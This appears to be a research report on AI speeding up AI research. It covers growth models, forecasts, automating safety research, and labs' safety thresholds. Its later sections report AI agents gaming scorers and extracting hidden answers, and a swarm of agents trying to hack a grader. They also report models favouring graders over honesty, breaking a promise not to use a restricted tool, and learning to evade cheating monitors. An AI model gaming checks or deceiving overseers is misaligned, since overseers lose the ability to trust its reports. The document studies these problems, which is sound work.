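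This is the pace at a single moment. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the same work achieves less later on. Let A stand for the software level, the product of all the compute multipliers found so far. With R&D compute fixed, a standard economic model of innovation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × labour^α

where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

When research has diminishing returns, a one-off speed-up raises the pace of progress only temporarily. Suppose that, before AI helped, a company's software level tripled every year, which required tripling its staff and chips every year. AI then makes its researchers 4 times as fast and never gets more helpful. The pace jumps to 2.1 times the old one, but the company now uses up ideas faster than its staff and chips grow. The pace falls to 1.2 times the old one after a year and 1.06 times after two.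 The company ends up back at its old speed, about eight months ahead of where it would have been.

If staff and chips grew as before, the labour uplift from AI would have to rise from 4 to about 12 after six months and about 39 after a year to keep the pace at 2.1 times the old one. A lasting acceleration therefore needs either a rapidly rising uplift or faster growth in chips.

### When growth accelerates by itself

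AI might supply the rising uplift, since better software produces better models, which do more research. Suppose AI does the research and the amount of AI labour grows as A^λ. Putting this into the previous formula gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Growth accelerates if αλ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if αλ is smaller. With α = 0.55, λ = 1 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 11%, so the next doubling takes about 10% less time. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, even though AI keeps doing more research.

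| Symbol | Meaning | What is known about its value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Software level | Estimates of its growth range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year |
| α | How much faster A grows with more labour | Greenblatt uses 0.55 and Cotra about 0.5, both as assumptions |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | About 1 if software and research inputs both triple each year, and lower if software grows faster |
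| λ | How much AI labour grows as software improves | Very uncertain; staff estimates at Anthropic imply about 0.6 |

If β is 1 and α is 0.55, λ would have to exceed 1.8, which means that each doubling of the software level would have to multiply AI labour by at least 3.5.

Cunningham and colleagues test an equivalent condition against public data. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

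return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the response of capability to software at 6.5, because multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has historically raised a model's score on Epoch AI's index by 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

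The actual gain per point was probably smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers have since become 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Even that is a high estimate, because it treats a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort. By Greenblatt's formula, 4 times the labour produces only 2.1 times the research, or about 5% more per point.

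Small changes to these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If the whole 4-fold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software improves 10-fold a year, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than 3-fold a year, the return on them is lower and the threshold is higher.

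The calibration is stronger evidence that the threshold is within reach than that Anthropic is below it. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose". They list several ways an acceleration could fade but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

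### The work AI does not speed up

The uplift from AI depends heavily on the work it leaves to people. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for programs that run partly in parallel, shows why. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of a researcher's work 10 times faster. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 5. By the same calculation, a labour uplift of 10 requires AI to help with at least 90% of what researchers do, including their meetings and thinking.

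*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between technology that gets more AI research out of each chip and technology that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. In the example, making AI twice as fast at its 80% of the work raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.2. Having AI take over half of the remaining work, at the original tenfold speed, instead raises it to 5.3 and lifts the ceiling from 5 to 10. A feedback loop that only gets more research out of each chip will soon be limited by the human part of the work, but one that keeps reducing that part can continue for longer. This is why research taste matters so much to the forecast.

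The same arithmetic applies to the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computation, making one of them 10 times more efficient reduces the total by a factor of 1.8, and no improvement to that part can reduce it by more than a factor of 2. Progress would come in a "growth spurt" and then stall until AI could improve the other part too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency can only become twice as fast.

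Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making trained models run faster, and less with designing new networks. Automatic benchmarks could therefore produce a real acceleration that ends once agents have found most of the improvements that are easy to score.

### How far fixed compute limits the pace

Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling. With enough AI labour, a fixed number of chips could support any pace, which is hard to believe if researchers need the chips to find out which ideas work. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a more general formula:

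pace = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here labour and compute both start at 1, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, which is close to Greenblatt's. When ρ is negative, unlimited labour alone can't raise the pace above 0.5^(1/ρ).

| ρ | Fastest possible pace with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
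| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Davidson reports economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be from about 2 to about 100. This range is too wide to settle the dispute, because a ceiling of 2 would rule out an explosion in software alone, while a ceiling of 100 would hardly matter until AI research had changed radically.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for compute at AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labour is a good substitute. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and extra labour adds almost nothing without extra compute. For example, if a company's largest model becomes 10 times larger and its experiments grow in proportion, the same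 chips can run only a tenth as many experiments. Which version applies depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a still more restrictive assumption. The equation it uses to forecast progress includes only compute for experiments and leaves out research labour, partly to keep the forecast simple. If this equation were literally true, AI labour could not speed up research at all. METR's conclusion that AI caused most of Anthropic's current acceleration is evidence against this, though weaker evidence if Anthropic also sped up the growth of its R&D compute.

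### Cotra's inference from doubled progress

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must now be, and then looks ahead:

1. Capabilities are improving twice as fast. They depend on training compute as well as software, and growth in training compute has not sped up, so software progress must have more than doubled. If the two used to contribute equally, software must now improve 3 times as fast. Cotra suggests about 2.5 to 3, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
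2. Software progress depends about equally on labour and on compute for experiments. With that compute unchanged, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9.
3. Several months of faster progress have used up easy improvements, so keeping up the pace now takes an uplift of perhaps 10.
4. If better models keep raising the uplift, the acceleration compounds. A "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

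Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less than an uplift of 10, because they would have to divide up the work and coordinate.

The first step depends on METR's doubling. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, METR's lower estimate of 1.4 requires software to improve only 1.8 times as fast as before. Squaring 1.8 gives an uplift of about 3.

The second step could be wrong in either direction. If Anthropic increased its R&D compute in step with the uplift, as Tadepalli argues, researchers need only be 2 to 3 times as fast. But if labour is a poor substitute for compute, they must be much faster than Cotra thinks. With ρ at −0.4 in Davidson's formula, the same software speed-up needs an uplift of 5 to 22. With ρ at −1, labour alone could never make software improve more than twice as fast. So if AI labour caused the whole acceleration, compute must limit progress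 less than the most pessimistic estimates of ρ imply.

The third step is sound within limits. In the earlier example, uplift had to rise from 4 to about 12 to maintain the pace for six months. That is close to Cotra's figure and to the 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff. By the same calculation, maintaining the pace for a full year would require an uplift of 39, far more than those staff reported. This suggests, in line with METR's view, that something besides AI labour contributed over the year as a whole.

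The fourth step holds only if αλ is greater than β, and a doubled pace does not show that it is. A company can move fast even if each gain does less than the previous one to speed up further progress. Cotra says the extrapolation holds only if progress compounds, so it shows how much is at stake more than how likely the outcome is.

Some evidence suggests that the acceleration won't stop soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd based on Anthropic's data about how much of its research AI does. Todd predicts that if the trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all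 of it by the end of that year. This would show that AI could do the work, but not that each round of improvement would be faster than the last.

### Delays, limits and links between companies

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, reaches a similar condition by a different route. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

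reproduction number = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose a better model could make research 10% more productive, but only half of that gain survives because people can't review the model's work fast enough. If further progress also becomes 4% harder, χa/σ is 0.5 × 10 / 4, or 1.25. A gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the notation used earlier, the ratio is αλ/β, provided that λ counts only the gains that survive.

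The formula does not include the company's basic speed. More staff or chips can help it find improvements faster, but they also make it use up opportunities faster. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that gains lead to further gains. In Burtsev's simulations, even weak feedback that always stays below the threshold of 1 makes a large difference, cutting the time AI takes to reach a level chosen to represent superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so these times are not forecasts.

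Even strong feedback is limited by how long an improvement takes to reach the next model that researchers use. If that takes six months and the number is 2, the extra progress from feedback can double at most once every six months, however much research the company does in between. The number can also fall below 1 as an approach runs out of opportunities, and rise again when someone finds a new approach. Progress would then come in bursts, like the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

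Burtsev's most unusual result is that progress can compound across an industry even when each company's gains would fade in isolation. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.8, so neither can amplify its own gains. Each also gets 0.3 units of progress from every unit the other makes, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. An improvement worth 10 units at one company then leads to 8 units there in the next round and 3 at the other. The total grows from 10 to 11, and it keeps growing by 10% a round.

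In a simulated network of actors that share a lot, AI goes from human-level ability to superintelligence in 2.8 years. In a network with 50% more research effort but weaker links between actors, this takes 4.4 years. Nobody has measured how strong these links are between real companies. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report to avoid helping rivals, so it evidently considers the links strong enough to worry about. If it is right, a study of one company will underestimate the feedback across the industry.

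### The case for slow or bounded growth

The most obvious constraint is the supply of chips, though compute is growing quickly at the moment. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone could not.

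Such growth will be hard to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute does not go to frontier AI, so the leading companies can still add compute by taking a larger share. Once they can no longer do that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips, and annual investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion. Local opposition also adds delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

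Scarce chips are a bigger problem if new methods work only at large scale. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm has no effect until a company has enough compute to use it, so even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for more chips. But they also suggest that companies may have looked for methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

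Work that is hard to score could limit growth in another way. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, so AI research could accelerate while progress on most other work remained slow. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Patel, who expects narrow gains to spread, thinks AI that excels at machine learning research could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Whether it could depends on the unscored parts of research, which Amdahl's law also makes the most important.

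Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the feedback will be strong enough for long enough. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagree most about the "software-only singularity", in which better AI makes ever better use of a fixed stock of chips and data. AI would have to improve by many factors of ten before progress faded, and do so fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the existing evidence doesn't justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027.

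Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Both men agreed that even a 20% chance justifies a serious plan. The gap between 20% and 50% is modest given how little anyone knows about β and λ.

Other forecasts vary just as widely, partly because they concern different events. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. AI could reach that point without growth in effective compute tripling, if improvements had become hard enough to find by then.

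### Observations that would tell the two sides apart

The pace of progress over the next year will be informative but not decisive. If Anthropic's index stays on its current trend, AI may be giving just enough extra help each month to offset diminishing returns. If the trend steepens further, that would be evidence of compounding, unless Anthropic had also bought many more chips. The early stages of compounding would be especially easy to miss because, with a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month development cycle, the extra progress from feedback would take more than three and a half years to double.

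A more direct test is to measure how much each new model speeds up research compared with the one before. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 does this for a single task. Repeating it on a representative sample of research work would show whether the gain per index point was approaching 15%. People who predict fast growth expect this gain to rise as AI takes over more of the work, while those who predict slow growth expect it to level off as researchers spend more of their time on what AI can't do.

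Companies could also find out how much a lack of compute slows their research. The cleanest experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said extra researchers would achieve little without more compute, a software-only explosion would look much less likely. Their answers would be guesses, but informed ones, because they make decisions about staff and compute every month.

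Some of the necessary data may soon be public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures on the share of its research that AI does and how it divides its compute, and gives a first set. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how much they spend on running AI for research. They could find no public data on that spending from any company, so anyone estimating λ still has to rely on what staff believe about their own productivity.

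## Whether safety research can be automated as quickly

AI companies hope that agents will also speed up safety research, which investigates whether a model could do harm and how to prevent it. Much of this is alignment research, which tries to make models do what their developers intend. But agents may speed up capability research more. If AI helps most with work that a computer can score, and a model's abilities are easier to score than its good behaviour, safety methods will fall further behind with each new model.

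Suppose computers can automatically grade 80% of the work in capability research but only 40% of the work in safety research, and AI does the gradable part 10 times faster. By Amdahl's law, capability research would speed up 3.6-fold and safety research 1.6-fold. Safety research would fall behind unless a company made up the difference by putting at least 2.3 times as many people and chips into it.

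The gap between how quickly safety research and other AI research can be automated may be smaller than it appears. Public records of discovery give only mixed support to the idea that whole fields move faster when a computer can score their results, and some safety questions are also easy to score.

### Safety questions with and without a score

A computer can score safety work when people already know the right answer. For instance, researchers can plant a fault in a model, such as a habit of recommending one company's products, and check whether a detection method finds it. They can also count how often a model shows a familiar fault, such as obeying prompt injections. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and a benchmark covers only the faults its designers thought of.

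It is much harder to score how a model will behave in untested situations. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 safety tests. If the tests are a random sample of its real work, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in 10 million tasks. But tests are not a random sample of future work, and the model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Passing a test is stronger evidence of capability than of safety. A model can't write a correct proof without being able to, but it can answer honestly in a test and dishonestly elsewhere. This is probably the best reason to think safety is harder to mark. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also describes the problems in alignment research as often much "fuzzier" than those in capability research.

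### Weak models supervising strong ones

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers simulate this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. Anthropic chose it for its April 2026 project on automating safety research partly because results can be measured with a single objective score.

The weak model in the main experiment had about half a billion weights and the strong one about four billion. Their task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The floor was the weak model's own accuracy, and the ceiling was the accuracy of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered when the strong model learned only from the weak one:

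share recovered = (strong model's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Within five days, the agents recovered 97% of the gap, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They did much better when each started with a different vague suggestion, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

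The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, who had tuned published methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers and see each score, so they were in effect choosing methods on the test. Some agents extracted hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

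The best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimated where the weak teacher was likely to be wrong and corrected those answers using the strong model's judgement. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

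That failure shows that success on small models does not guarantee success on large ones, but the agents' best ideas may still work at scale. Anthropic describes the method that failed as the agents' most effective, but in the paper it is one of several leading ideas and had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their way of getting the strong model's judgement was too crude.

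A more basic limit is that the researchers could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers. When people supervise an AI that knows more than they do, nobody can calculate the ceiling. Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents that can judge fuzzier work, such as research plans. This would work only if the methods carried over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them, and the mixed results on coding are a reason for caution.

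### Familiar faults and unknown ones

In Anthropic's August study, agents worked on faults that had good tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, depending on the fault. The lowest figure was for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong.

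Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven faults the researchers addressed. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents can search through many fixes quickly than that their ideas are better.

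In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best fix closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each model can help align the next, but the score covers only those ten faults and is the best of more than 50 attempts.

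Chen, Wen and Kirchner think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, even if agents keep making progress on it, because they expect two difficulties as models improve. Agents can't work on a fault so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it. Some faults may also appear only when a model works by itself for days, so agents could test far fewer fixes than they can with half-hour trials.

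### How training can teach a model to please its grader

Training against a score strengthens whatever led the model to score well. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both approaches produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

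1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and papers, saying that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how often each used the first style.

If the first copy uses that style in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the model leans towards the grader by 40 percentage points. A model that followed users instead would show a gap in the other direction.

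To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). These planted faults exposed a problem with an earlier version of the method, which gave roughly the same result whichever party the documents described. The final version identified the right party for all three models on short programming tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions leaned further towards the grader, while their leanings between other parties changed comparatively little.

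The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

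The late version broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before reading any documents, so its good behaviour depended heavily on being told that honesty earned reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during this kind of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple version of such a relationship. In each batch of training, the weight on a behaviour changes by

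change in weight = k × share of attempts × average advantage

where k is a constant for the training recipe and the advantage is how far the behaviour's marks exceed the average. A habit that appears in 20% of attempts therefore gains weight ten times as fast as an equally rewarding one that appears in 2%. Grader-pleasing could start out rare, grow slowly and then spread much faster.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind can help in only 10 attempts, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. But doing each task as intended is also a general strategy, so varied training won't necessarily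 produce a model that seeks reward. The outcome depends on which habit is more common at the start and how often the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

The evidence from o3 comes from one company's model and mostly from coding. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. OpenAI has also added a small amount of training on good traits to a broader training run. The resulting model was harder to steer towards harm and did better on dozens of tests that had not been used in training, covering deception, reward hacking and other problems. These results make it less likely that training against scores always teaches models to please graders. But higher test scores alone can't rule out that a model has learned to do this, because such a model would also do well on tests.

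### Grader-pleasing models as safety researchers

A model that exaggerates its results to please its grader is a bigger problem in safety research than in engineering. If it overstates the benefit of a new data filter, the company will probably find out when the next large model performs worse than expected. Exaggerating how well a monitor catches deception may be harder to notice, because a monitor that misses deception may report fewer problems, just as it would if there were less deception to find.

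Milder forms of this already occur. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely train on the test set or play down problems to get better scores. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents tried to hack into their grader. The agents in Anthropic's August study cheated only occasionally, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

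Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the obvious remedy, penalising cheating during training, can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method instead directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had not detected, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

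### How much time safety research needs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a modest slowdown could let safety research catch up. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Safety researchers would still be free to use new models during his proposed waiting period.

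Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI doing some of the research. He doubts people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and calls companies' plans for automating the work "nebulous". Since America's lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks necessary, he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

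Part of the disagreement is about the goal, since an extra year or two could greatly reduce a risk without making it very small. The rest depends largely on which safety problems remain. If agents do automatically scored work 10 times faster, two extra years provide 20 years' worth of progress on faults with good tests, but only two years' worth on questions that people still have to judge. Amodei's estimate is more plausible if the main dangers resemble faults that researchers can already observe and measure. The results on familiar faults support this optimism, but only for those faults.

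Amodei's comparison with bacteria also points to a weakness in his argument. If the models of 2023 were too simple to show how today's would go wrong, today's may be too simple to show how superintelligent ones will. His best reply is that current models already deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can at least study early forms of the behaviour that worries them. If new kinds of fault appear as models improve, Lifland's longer estimate is safer, because extra time spent on today's models would leave some of the most important work undone.

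## The thresholds and restrictions AI companies have set for themselves

A company can slow its own capability research to give safety research more time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described a threshold, a point at which AI's contribution to AI research would call for stronger safeguards. A threshold has no effect until the company decides that its models have reached it. An example is a rule that outsiders must review the company's risk report once AI doubles its pace of research. A restriction, such as a rule that a new model may not help build its successor for two weeks, applies now, whatever the models can do.

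All three companies have had thresholds for some time. Anthropic announced its restriction on building successors on 30 November 2026, and no other large developer appears to have one like it.

### Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's models reach the threshold for automated research in either of two cases:

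- They could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The current dispute is over the second case, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

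In Anthropic's illustration of the doubling, training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows as much in one year as it normally would in two, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The company warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, methods would improve only 1.46 times as fast if R&D compute stayed the same. Training compute would still grow at its old rate, so overall progress would speed up by a factor of only (1 + 1.46) / 2, or 1.23.

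The July version also settles a case that had caused confusion. Suppose improvements have become so hard to find that Anthropic's pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, yet the models improve no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. This is sensible for a test meant to detect runaway growth, but it means AI could take over most of a company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as the measured pace stayed the same. Google DeepMind's October account of its own progress resembles this case.

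Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It reworded the test in April and again in July, noting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What happens when Anthropic's models cross it

Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge partly because one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic explains this reasoning more fully in its current policy, arguing that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best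 models.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, its own plans are to:

- run ambitious security projects aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything";
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
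- make its own testers better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find such flaws;
- publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong case that neither a team backed by a leading state nor its own chief executive could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Tampering matters because AI already takes part in the analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

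Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the industry recommendations alone. It commits to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will very soon have a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither covers a close race against a competitor with weak safety measures, which is the situation companies most fear. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it does not commit to one.

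### The levels OpenAI and Google DeepMind use

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a category for AI self-improvement with two levels, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for AI that accelerates machine-learning research and another for AI that automates it. The security levels in the table come from a scale by the research organisation RAND. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable states.

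| Company and level | What the models would have to do | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all research staff, or double the pace of progress | The planned safeguards, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report |
| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
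| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Security at about RAND level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Security at about RAND level 4, and a reviewed safety case before large-scale internal use |

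OpenAI attaches the strongest consequence to the highest level. A company that doubled its rate of progress would meet Anthropic's condition but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so it can decide whether a factor of 1.5 or 2 counts.

OpenAI is also trying to build something close to what its Critical level describes. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August, and that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions and need less supervision. If that system reached the Critical level, the 2025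 framework would require OpenAI to stop development until it had adequate safeguards. That rule may no longer exist by 2028, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

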